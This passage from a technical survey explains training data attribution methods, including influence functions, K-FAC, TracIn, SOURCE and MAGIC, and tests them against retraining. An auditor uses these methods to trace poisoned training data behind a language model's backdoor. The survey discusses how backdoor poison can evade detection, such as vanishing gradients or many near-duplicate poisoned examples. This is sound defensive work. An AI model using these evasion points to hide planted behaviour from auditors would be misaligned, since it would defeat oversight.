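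Schioppa and colleagues blame the linear, first-order expansion, while Bae and colleagues found almost no linearisation error. These findings are compatible because a linear approximation can be excellent for small changes to the model and useless for larger ones. Bae and colleagues measured the error inside the PBRF, where two penalties keep the model close to where it was, whereas Schioppa and colleagues let training continue without any penalty.

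Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effects of a limited amount of fine-tuning but should not be expected to predict those of full retraining. They used the scores this way to correct wrong predictions. For each wrong prediction, they took the 50 training examples that most supported it, gave them the right label, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On film reviews, this clearly beat relabelling random examples with the same wrong label, but on images it raised the success rate by only 2%.

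### What the cheaper curvatures leave out

Even without $R$, the Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian. LiSSA can handle a matrix this large, but it has to run again for every query. Bae and colleagues ran it for 5,000 or 10,000 steps, repeated five times, and had to tune the scaling to make the series converge. They also note that stopping the series early has the same effect as adding damping, so the auditor may be using more damping than she thinks.

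K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes the matrix itself smaller. It first ignores all curvature that links one layer of the network with another, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for one example is the product of the layer's inputs $a$ and the slopes $b$ of the loss at the layer's outputs. The exact block is therefore an average over examples of $aa^\top \otimes bb^\top$, where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC averages the two factors separately:

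$$\overline{aa^\top \otimes bb^\top} \;\approx\; \overline{aa^\top} \otimes \overline{bb^\top}.$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the exact block has a trillion entries. The two factors have a million entries each, and inverting them separately is enough to invert their product. The factors can be computed in one pass over the training data and reused for every later query.

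The approximation would be exact if inputs and slopes were independent, but they generally are not. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that K-FAC cannot represent input patterns that produce both high activations and large errors. A rare trigger might well be such a pattern. EK-FAC corrects part of the error. It keeps the directions (eigenvectors) that K-FAC finds, but measures the size of the gradients along each one in a further pass over the data instead of multiplying the sizes from the two factors. It cannot correct a direction that K-FAC got wrong.

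| Curvature | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton with LiSSA | The bending of the network, and the later terms of the series |
| Block-diagonal Gauss-Newton | Also every interaction between layers |
| EK-FAC | Also any coupling between K-FAC's directions |
| K-FAC | Also the measured size along each direction |
| Gradient similarity | All curvature |

### Whether better curvature gives better scores

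More faithful matrices generally gave better scores in a test by Hong and colleagues, though this wasn't guaranteed, because so many assumptions had already failed. They used networks small enough for them to compute the full Hessian, trained on 1,617 tiny images of digits. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 networks on random halves of the data and checked how well the scores predicted which halves would give a higher or lower loss on a query. The full Hessian did best or tied with the Gauss-Newton matrix, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC, and K-FAC, in that order.

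They also split the total decline from the full Hessian to K-FAC into steps. For an eight-layer network, the table gives each step's share of the matrix error and of the lost prediction quality.

| Step | Matrix error, 10 epochs | Lost quality, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 1,000 epochs | Lost quality, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
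| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Early in training, the Gauss-Newton substitution causes hardly any of the matrix error but most of the harm to the scores. This is consistent with the formula for $R$, whose weights are large while the model still fits its data badly. It also qualifies the argument from the PBRF. Dropping $R$ is exact for that objective, but Hong and colleagues compared the scores with retraining, for which $R$ evidently contains useful information. A language model that has seen most of its text only once may resemble the ten-epoch case more than the thousand-epoch one. But Hong and colleagues used no damping (they discarded directions with a curvature below $10^{-4}$ in size), and they warn that the ranking may not carry over to larger networks or to transformers.

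In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on GPT-2-type language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed all sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, from the training text and trained a second model on the rest. They then took queries that only the first model got right and checked whether the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions. For facts, the best method was TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the correlations between compressed gradients, and K-FAC came close. Gradient similarity, which uses no curvature, was the weakest throughout, so including curvature helps.

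Influence scores can be better than nothing and still perform poorly. For the easiest construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the relevant property, but the figure was at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. The results also depend on comparing a correct sentence with a minimally different wrong one, which an auditor will not always have. They come from a single training run per model.

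Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC, although Hong and colleagues had attributed the largest part of the matrix error at ten epochs to leaving it out. The two results do not contradict each other, because Sindlinger and colleagues used compressed gradients scaled to equal length and judged scores by the content of the sentences, not by retraining. K-FAC seems a reasonable place to start for an auditor who has a whole corpus to score. If a few queries justify more computation, she can use the method in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), which speeds up LiSSA-style iterations with EK-FAC. The iterations restore the links between layers that EK-FAC leaves out, and Hong and colleagues report that this improves accuracy across several architectures.

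## Scoring examples from the training path

Scores from the final model depend on the curvature at the point where training happened to stop. The training run gives more direct evidence, because each time training uses an example, the parameters move a little and the loss on the query rises or falls. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed adding up these changes, a method called TracIn. An auditor with a few model checkpoints saved during training can compute a version of TracIn from gradients alone.

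### The fall in loss at a single step

Suppose that each training step uses one example. At step $t$ the parameters are $\theta_t$, and gradient descent moves them against the gradient of example $z$, with the learning rate $\eta_t$ setting the size of the move:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

For a small move, the change in the query loss is the dot product of the query's gradient with the move. The loss therefore falls by about

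$$L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that helps the model with $z$ also helps it with $q$, and the result is positive. TracIn adds up these terms over all the steps that used $z$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

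Real training averages the gradients of a batch of $b$ examples, so each example gets $1/b$ of the credit for the step.

If each training step uses one example and the scores use the exact changes in loss instead of the approximation, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query loss during training, because every step is credited to an example. This holds for any loss surface and any stopping point, so TracIn doesn't need stationarity or positive curvature. It also doesn't require inverting a matrix or choosing a damping value. The training run doesn't have to be repeatable, because the score describes a run that has already happened.

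Scoring examples from the training path still assumes linearity, but in a weaker form that requires only each separate step to be small. Pruthi and colleagues checked this on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. The predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps for 100 test images had a correlation of 0.978.

### Checkpoints in place of steps

Following every step would mean replaying the whole of training. The practical version uses $k$ checkpoints instead:

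$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i}).$$

The formula assumes that training used every example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It also replaces the parameters at the time each example was used with those of the next checkpoint. This discards the order of the examples. Pruthi and colleagues consider that an improvement in a sense, since another run would shuffle the examples differently.

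The assumption suits a classifier trained on its data many times, with a checkpoint saved after each pass, but it suits language-model pretraining badly. A document used once, halfway through training, still gets a term from every checkpoint, including those saved before it was used. Pruthi and colleagues also give an interpretation that fits this case, in which the sum estimates the effect the example would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint. Under that interpretation, an auditor can even score a document that was never in the corpus.

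The table gives a small example of why the earlier checkpoints matter. It uses one query and two training examples, one that the model learned early and one that it never fully learned.

| | Early checkpoint, $\eta = 0.1$ | Late checkpoint, $\eta = 0.01$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the query | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | |
| Gradient of the example learned early | (2, 0) | (0.1, 0) | |
| Its term in the score | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
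| Gradient of the example never quite learned | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | |
| Its term in the score | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 |

Over the whole path, the example learned early scores nearly four times as high as the other, but at the late checkpoint it scores only a fifth as high. By then its term has shrunk by a factor of 200, because the learning rate is 10 times smaller and the example's own gradient is 20 times smaller. The model already fits the example, so its gradient is small and barely changes the parameters.

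*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this shrinkage to the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss for a word contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. If $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.96, the factor falls from 0.8 to 0.04, the same twentyfold drop as in the table. A successful backdoor gives the attacker's output a high probability, so the poisoned examples that taught it may have almost no gradient left for an auditor to measure.

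Yu and colleagues removed the factor by replacing cross-entropy with $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient points in the same direction. They tested this on a language model fine-tuned on invented facts, with 50 documents for each fact. The plain dot product of gradients put 1% of the right documents among the 50 highest-scoring ones, and the new loss raised this to 35%. Using checkpoints did not solve the problem by itself, since TracIn with ordinary cross-entropy found fewer than 35% of the right documents in every version of the test.

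### Which checkpoints to use

Isonuma and Titov note in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) that people often use only the last checkpoint because using several takes a lot of compute. Each checkpoint requires a gradient for every training example. The last checkpoint is a poor choice if the example that matters was learned early. In the digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with step-by-step TracIn than the last checkpoint did.

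Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and more of them where it falls faster. They advise against checkpoints from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, and from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) sets a similar rule, placing three checkpoints at large drops in the validation loss. The choice of checkpoint also affects which examples are found. On a set of photographs with some deliberately wrong labels, scoring with the checkpoint from epoch 30 found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 found more of the mislabelled trucks.

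When an auditor has a known bad output, the average loss may be a poor guide for choosing checkpoints, because a backdoor affects so few inputs that the model could learn it without any visible drop in the average. TracIn divides the fall in the *query* loss among the training examples, so it makes sense to plot that loss across all the saved checkpoints, which needs no gradients, and to choose the ones around the fall.

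### Adam and oversized gradients

TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but nearly all large language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its square, and moves the parameter by roughly $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. A parameter whose gradients are usually tiny therefore takes steps about as large as those of other parameters.

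Adam's per-parameter scaling can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a training example has the gradient $(1, 0.02)$ and the query has $(1,-1)$. Their dot product is 0.98, so TracIn scores the example as supporting the query output. If $\sqrt v$ is 1 for the first parameter and 0.01 for the second, Adam, ignoring momentum, rescales the example's gradient to $(1, 2)$. The dot product becomes $1-2=-1$, and the step raises the query loss.

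Pruthi and colleagues knew that the one-step formula has to change for other optimisers, but they expected the checkpoint formula to keep its form. LESS, a later method for selecting fine-tuning data, changes the checkpoint formula too. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes LESS as TracIn on gradients scaled by Adam, with cosine similarity in place of the dot product. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports that this version consistently selected better data than the plain one when the model was trained with Adam. LESS requires Adam's running averages from each checkpoint as well as the parameters.

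Another weakness of the dot product is that it depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. A training example that the model gets badly wrong has a large gradient, so it can get a large positive or negative score on queries that have little to do with it. Pruthi and colleagues had this problem with encyclopedia articles and photographs, and removed misclassified training examples from their lists of influential examples before looking for a pattern. Large gradients are useful for finding wrong labels, and self-influence computed with TracIn did well at that. But they make it harder to trace a single bad output, and the usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its length.

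### Influence over the course of pretraining

Pythia is a family of language models whose makers published 154 checkpoints from each training run, along with the order of the data. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used 18 of these runs, with models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to see how influence changes as training goes on. They did not want the answer to depend on a choice of query, so they credited each step with how much closer it brought the parameters to their final values $\theta_T$. If the step moves the parameters by $\Delta_t$, the squared distance falls by

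$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\,\Delta_t^\top(\theta_T-\theta_t) - \lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2.$$

They then divided the credit among the sequences in the batch according to their gradients.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, no more than roughly 1% of the sampled sequences pushed the model away from its final state, but near the end 8 to 10% did. Text that the largest model predicted poorly contributed most in the middle of training. Literature was more prominent among the strong contributors early in training, and science and computing were more prominent later. This shift appeared across model sizes and across random seeds, except in one run already known to be faulty.

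Nishida and colleagues also computed TracIn-style scores using held-out text from four domains as the queries. With these queries, the pattern depended heavily on the domain, and the crossover did not consistently appear. A document's apparent influence can therefore depend on both the query and when the model trained on it.

The measure used by Nishida and colleagues would not find poison directly, because the final parameters of a poisoned model already include the poison's effect, and a poisoned document that produced this effect counts as a contributor like any other. But the study includes a rare test of how much accuracy is lost by using checkpoints instead of every training step. For the smallest model, they retrained three stretches of 1,000 steps, saved every step, and compared the exact contributions with those computed from checkpoints. The correlation was 0.62 for the stretch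 that began at step 1,000, 0.81 at step 10,000 and 0.95 at step 100,000. Checkpoints are therefore most accurate late in training, when the parameters barely move and, by TracIn's definition of influence, there is the least to explain. The exact contributions also assume plain gradient descent, although Pythia was trained with Adam, an adaptive optimiser, so these correlations don't measure the error caused by that mismatch.

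### Credit for a past fall is not the effect of removal

Leave-one-out retraining shows what the model would do without an example, while TracIn measures how much the loss fell at the training steps that used it. The results differ when other examples could have produced the same reduction in loss, or when later training undoes it.

Suppose two training examples each halve the query loss whenever training uses them, a kind of redundancy that *Simfluence* (2023) was designed to model. If the loss starts at 4, the first example lowers it to 2 and the second lowers it to 1. The exact version of TracIn therefore gives them credits of 2 and 1, which differ only because of the examples' order. Removing either example leaves a final loss of 2, so each has a removal effect of 1. Removing both leaves a loss of 4, a rise of 3, which equals the sum of the credits but not the sum of the individual removal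 effects.

Pruthi and colleagues argue for TracIn on the grounds that deleting one of several near copies changes almost nothing, even though the copies together were influential. An attacker who plants fifty variations on one poisoned example creates this situation, and an auditor who wants to find all fifty might reasonably prefer a measure of each example's contribution during training to an estimate of the effect of removing it.

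The argument is weaker when later training changes an example's effect. Suppose an example shifts the parameters slightly along a direction with curvature $h$. Each later step of gradient descent multiplies the shift by $1-\eta h$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, less than 1% of the shift remains after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% remains, and with a curvature of −0.1, the shift has grown by 64%. TracIn assigns the example the same score in all three cases. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) calls the missing factor Hessian transport, and notes that scores of this type leave it out because it takes so much computation.

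The factor's effect is visible in real training runs. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) reports that examples from roughly the first 2,000 steps, when gradients are large, keep much of their influence until the end of training. Examples from the next stretch of training end up with less influence than earlier or later ones.

Isonuma and Titov compared TracIn's estimates with the effects of actually removing data from pretraining. They trained a model of 125 million parameters on eight text collections, then retrained it without each collection in turn, and measured the loss on toxic statements, biased sentences and false answers. When the collections were of equal size, TracIn's estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.21, 0.08 and 0.59, respectively. When the sizes differed, the correlations were −0.19, 0.18 and 0.08. Using checkpoints 10,000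 steps apart may partly explain these results, but an auditor could not rely on such estimates to decide which data to delete.

### Carrying a removal forward

To predict a removal, a score has to include those later factors. Write $H_t$ for the Hessian of the batch at step $t$. Removing $z$ from step $k$ shifts the parameters by $\frac{\eta_k}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$, and every later step multiplies that shift by $I-\eta_t H_t$. The resulting rise in the query loss is the influence score

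$$S(z,q) \approx \sum_{k:\,z\in B_k}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\;\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=k+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_k),$$

where $B_k$ is the batch at step $k$ and the latest step stands leftmost in the product. This method is called unrolling. If all the Hessians were zero, the product would disappear and the formula would resemble TracIn's, except that it takes the query's gradient at the end of training instead of at step $k$. Like TracIn, unrolling requires neither convergence nor a unique minimum.

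The formula above still assumes plain gradient descent. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that also accounts for the removal's effect on the optimiser's running averages. They trained models with AdamW, removed single examples from single steps, reran the rest of training, and correlated the measured changes with the scores from both formulas.

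| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

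For the two language models, the AdamW version raises the correlation by 74% to 102% across all the learning rates tested. Most of the remaining error comes from the linear approximation. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training, which makes it harder to trace poison that entered early in a long run.

### SOURCE

Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no one who had done it on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their paper, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduces SOURCE, an approximation that divides training into a few segments. It assumes that within each segment the gradients and Hessians vary around a constant average, independently from step to step.

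The product of thousands of matrices then has a simple form. Consider a direction with average curvature $\sigma$, in a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. A shift from an earlier segment gets multiplied by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$, so training forgets it quickly where the curvature is high and slowly where it is low. The example's own effect during the segment is its average gradient, divided by the number of training examples $n$ and multiplied by

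$$F(\sigma) = \frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

This is close to $1/\sigma$ for high curvature, as in the classical influence formula, and levels off at $\eta K$ for low curvature because training ended before it could grow further.

The curve looks much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, which is the classical formula with damping. For example, a segment of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 corresponds to a damping of 0.1. Damped influence scores are therefore roughly what SOURCE gives with a single segment, and the damping, which had no such interpretation before, reflects how long the model trained.

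In practice SOURCE takes its curvature from EK-FAC, and therefore leaves out any negative curvature. In the two-parameter saddle from the previous section, this means replacing the curvature of −0.1 with 0. $F$ then predicts that the query loss rises by $1.4/n$, $7.5/n$ and $20.5/n$ by the time the learning rates add up to 1, 7 and 20. The actual rises were $1.5/n$, $10.6/n$ and $64/n$, so the predictions have the right sign but are much too small after long training.

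Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC scores from the final model. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces this to three times. The auditor doesn't have to know which step used which example. She can also treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments and estimate how much of a pretraining document's effect survived the fine-tuning, which she can't do with scores from the final model.

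SOURCE did best where the classical assumptions fail most clearly. On networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, it predicted the results of retraining better than both TracIn and influence functions. TracIn also beat influence functions there, although influence functions do better on well-trained networks. However, the largest model in SOURCE's tests had 120 million parameters. SOURCE also recovered no more than 35% of the right documents for the invented facts of Yu and colleagues, using a model with 4 billion parameters and ordinary cross-entropy.

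### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly, without segments or average Hessians. It works backwards through the steps of training to find how the weight of each training example affects the query loss, much as ordinary backpropagation works backwards through a network's layers to find how each parameter affects the loss. It starts with the gradient of the query loss at the end of training. For each step, from last to first, it loads the model's state and the batch, computes how much each example in the batch contributed through that step, and carries the gradient back to the previous state. A single backward pass scores all the training examples for one query.

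The state can include Adam's running averages as well as the parameters, which removes the optimiser mismatch. To save memory, the algorithm keeps only about $\log T$ states for $T$ steps and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on a small image classifier took 15 minutes on a single GPU. Ilyas and Engstrom also tried two other methods, including EK-FAC, which were 20 to 100 times slower. Those methods can reuse most of their work for further queries, while MAGIC's computation must be repeated for each one. An auditor could use MAGIC on a few bad outputs of a fine-tuned model, but it would hardly be practical for a large pretraining run.

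She would also need the complete recipe for the training run. MAGIC estimates how this particular model would have turned out without an example, given the same starting parameters and the same order of data. Repeatability holds by construction when these are fixed, and the scores then predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data almost perfectly. But the method can't be applied to a downloaded model if nobody can replay its training.

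Scoring examples from the training path requires the whole training procedure to be smooth, as well as the loss. A small change in an example's weight must not change the derivative abruptly. Many standard procedures don't meet this requirement, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom's simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but any poison in those first steps then gets no score.

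In long runs, the gradient can grow too large to represent as it is carried back through training. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model of 86 million parameters that had trained for 30,518 steps on web text and arithmetic. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backwards. At 0.45% a step, it would be more than $10^{59}$ times as large by the beginning of the run, and a 32-bit floating-point number overflows at about $3\times10^{38}$. Almost 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the gradient's size on the way back made the scores finite, but they barely agreed with the results of retraining.

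Windows of 100 training steps, each starting from a saved checkpoint, worked well on a model with 152 million parameters. The dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint was almost unrelated to the results of retraining on the same windows, so following the training path is worthwhile even over 100 steps. To use such windows, an auditor has to know roughly when the model learned the bad behaviour, which she can estimate from the query loss at the saved checkpoints.

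Lee and colleagues also compared how the same blocks of text ranked in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and found correlations of at most 0.09. In every run, however, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A list of individual suspect blocks from one run may therefore be of very little use in predicting which blocks would matter if the model were retrained with a new seed.

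## Checking the scores against retraining

An influence score predicts how removing training data would change the model, so an auditor can test it by removing some data, retraining, and comparing the result with the prediction. Nobody can do this for a whole corpus, but retraining a few hundred times may be feasible for a short fine-tuning run or a smaller version of the model.

The auditor first has to decide what the scores should predict. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), a major lesson of recent work is the need to separate the target from the method of estimating it. Bae and colleagues found that scores can track the PBRF closely and still fail a test against retraining. If the auditor plans to delete the suspected examples and train from scratch, she should test the scores against training from scratch. The procedure then has five steps.

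1. Choose the queries, including some that the model gets badly wrong and some that it handles well.
2. Choose what to remove, either single examples or random subsets of a fixed size.
3. Retrain without each of them, using several seeds. (A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data.)
4. Retrain a few times with nothing removed, to see how much the query loss changes anyway.
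5. Correlate the predicted changes with the measured ones.

### Two measures of agreement

Leave-one-out correlation tests single examples. If $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the model retrained without $z_i$, the measured effect on a query $q$ is

$$\Delta(z_i,q) = L(q,\hat\theta_{-i}) - L(q,\hat\theta),$$

and the test correlates $S(z_i,q)$ with $\Delta(z_i,q)$ over a set of training examples. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of values, so it only asks whether the order is right.

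The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests random subsets. The auditor draws subsets $R_1,\dots,R_M$, each containing a fraction $p$ of the training set, and retrains without each one. She predicts the effect of removing a subset by adding up its members' scores:

$$\text{LDS}(q) = \text{Spearman}_j\Big(\sum_{z\in R_j} S(z,q),\;\; L(q,\hat\theta_{-R_j}) - L(q,\hat\theta)\Big).$$

The usual report is an average over many queries. Since the prediction is a sum, the LDS tests additivity along with everything else.

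Leave-one-out correlation suits an auditor who wants to say that a particular document caused a particular answer, while the LDS is for predicting how the model would behave after part of the data is deleted. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, also recommend the LDS for predicting the effects of changing the data. For identifying the data behind a behaviour, they prefer to measure how close the estimated scores are to exact scores, which is possible only when exact scores are available.

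Neither correlation measures whether the predictions are the right size. A method whose scores are all a hundred times too large can still have a correlation of 1. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale EK-FAC's predictions to plot them on the same axes as the measured losses, because the predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. This doesn't affect a ranking, but it means such scores can't be used to estimate how large an effect a deletion would have.

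### The first tests

Koh and Liang first tested influence scores on a model that meets the classical assumptions, a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters that classifies digits. They picked a test image the model misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest positive or negative scores. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

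Their test on the unconverged convolutional network, which gave a Pearson correlation of 0.86, was narrower because it used only the 100 most influential training images. The network was still improving slowly; another 500,000 iterations lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. For several years, this test on a tiny network was one of very few demonstrations that influence scores worked on deep networks.

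### Weight decay, depth and the choice of query

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether the result extended to other networks. They started with a network small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly, which removed any error from LiSSA. It had one hidden layer of five units and classified irises into three species from four measurements of each flower. They trained it for 60,000 iterations on the full data set and used the test flower with the highest loss as the query. They then tested the top sixth of the training flowers by retraining for 7,500 steps from the trained parameters.

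Basu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 when they trained with weight decay and 0.508 when they trained without it. Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the training loss, which adds $2\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. In the formula for the score, this term looks the same as damping, but the penalty also applies during training and retraining, so it changes the curvature of the actual loss. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, so they had to add a damping of 0.001 to the formula, though the models were retrained without it. The predicted parameter shifts were then far from the actual ones.

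The scores also became less accurate as networks grew. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation dropped considerably in networks eight layers deep. The largest curvature of the loss rose with depth, which Basu and colleagues thought might explain part of the decline. Stronger weight decay raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72 in one of the deeper networks.

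They then tested standard image classifiers. The table gives some of the rank correlations for digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Digits, hardest query | Digits, hardest query, no weight decay | Digits, median query | Photographs, hardest query | Photographs, hardest query, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.82 | – | – |
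| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The smallest network did best and ResNet-50 did badly throughout, but some of the other results don't fit the summary "weight decay helps, depth hurts". On photographs, VGG13 and ResNet-18 did better without weight decay. Each figure comes from one query and only 40 training examples, so chance alone can move a rank correlation by 0.2 or 0.3. The correlations also depend heavily on the query, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 on the small convolutional network. An auditor therefore can't test the method on one query and assume that the result carries over to the output she cares about.

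The hardest result to interpret came from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, scored the training set for two queries, and retrained for two epochs without each of the 50 top images. All the correlations between the scores and the measured changes in loss were below 0.15. They also trained the original model for two more epochs with nothing removed, and the loss on one query fell by 0.679 while the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Since two ordinary epochs can change a loss that much, the change measured after removing one photograph in 1.2 million is weak evidence of that photograph's influence.

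### Faults in the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times from different random starting points. They found no significant effect of depth or width on the rank correlation, and attributed the earlier finding to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. They confirmed that regularised models gave better scores.

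The study by Epifano and colleagues is a useful correction to earlier work, though not quite a replication. They calculated influence only for the last layer's parameters and retrained only that layer. Training the last layer with the lower layers frozen is close to logistic regression, however many layers the network has, so the design removes much of the non-convexity that depth would introduce. The scores still failed on larger networks. In ten repetitions on digits and photographs, they correlated significantly with the retraining results only for a small fully connected network, and their accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

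They had two complaints about the test itself, one of which was about Spearman correlation. They showed an iris network and a digit network that both had a correlation of about 0.85, even though the predicted and measured changes agreed apart from their scale for the iris network and differed substantially for the digit network. An auditor should plot the predicted changes against the measured ones before relying on the correlation, although this matters less to someone who only needs a ranking.

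The other complaint was about retraining from the trained parameters instead of from scratch. Epifano and colleagues tracked the query loss during this retraining. It settled smoothly in the iris network but jumped around in the digit network, which suggests that the digit model had left the minimum where the scores were valid. Basu and colleagues had checked this shortcut against training from scratch and found similar results, but Bae and colleagues later found a large warm-start gap between the two in several networks.

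Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the tests are flawed, they are not evidence that influence scores are inaccurate. That is fair, but it also means an auditor has no evidence from these tests that the scores are accurate.

### When the seed matters more than the example

The ImageNet control points to a deeper problem, which is that two networks trained on the same data can differ by more than the effect of any one example.

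Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often this happens. They used training sets small enough to test every pair of training example and query. One had 150 digits, tested with 900 queries, and the other had 500 photographs, tested with 500 queries. They trained models with and without each training example from ten seeds, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. They then used a t-test to check whether the average effect of removal could be distinguished from zero. The table gives the mean p-value over all pairs. A p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least as large as the one measured if removal had no real effect.

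| Data and network | New starting parameters each time | Only the order of the data changes |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, two-layer network | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| Photographs, two-layer network | 0.692 | 0.487 |

With new starting parameters, the typical effect of a training example was indistinguishable from noise, even though each example made up 1/150 or 1/500 of the data. The test probably overstates the significance of the effects, because it treats all 2,500 pairings of the 50 models on each side as independent. Effects were harder to distinguish from noise in larger networks. When only the order of the digits changed, the mean p-value rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 with a third layer and 0.786 for a vision transformer.

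Scores vary with the seed as well. *f-INE* (2025) reports that reshuffling the data alone made influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a method based on compressed gradients) inconsistent. It proposes comparing whole distributions of gradient dot products with and without an example, instead of two single numbers. But stable scores are not necessarily accurate. Nguyen and colleagues call the cosine similarity of gradients overconfident in their digit experiment because it was very stable across seeds, with a mean p-value of 0.003, while the real effects it was supposed to estimate were mostly noise.

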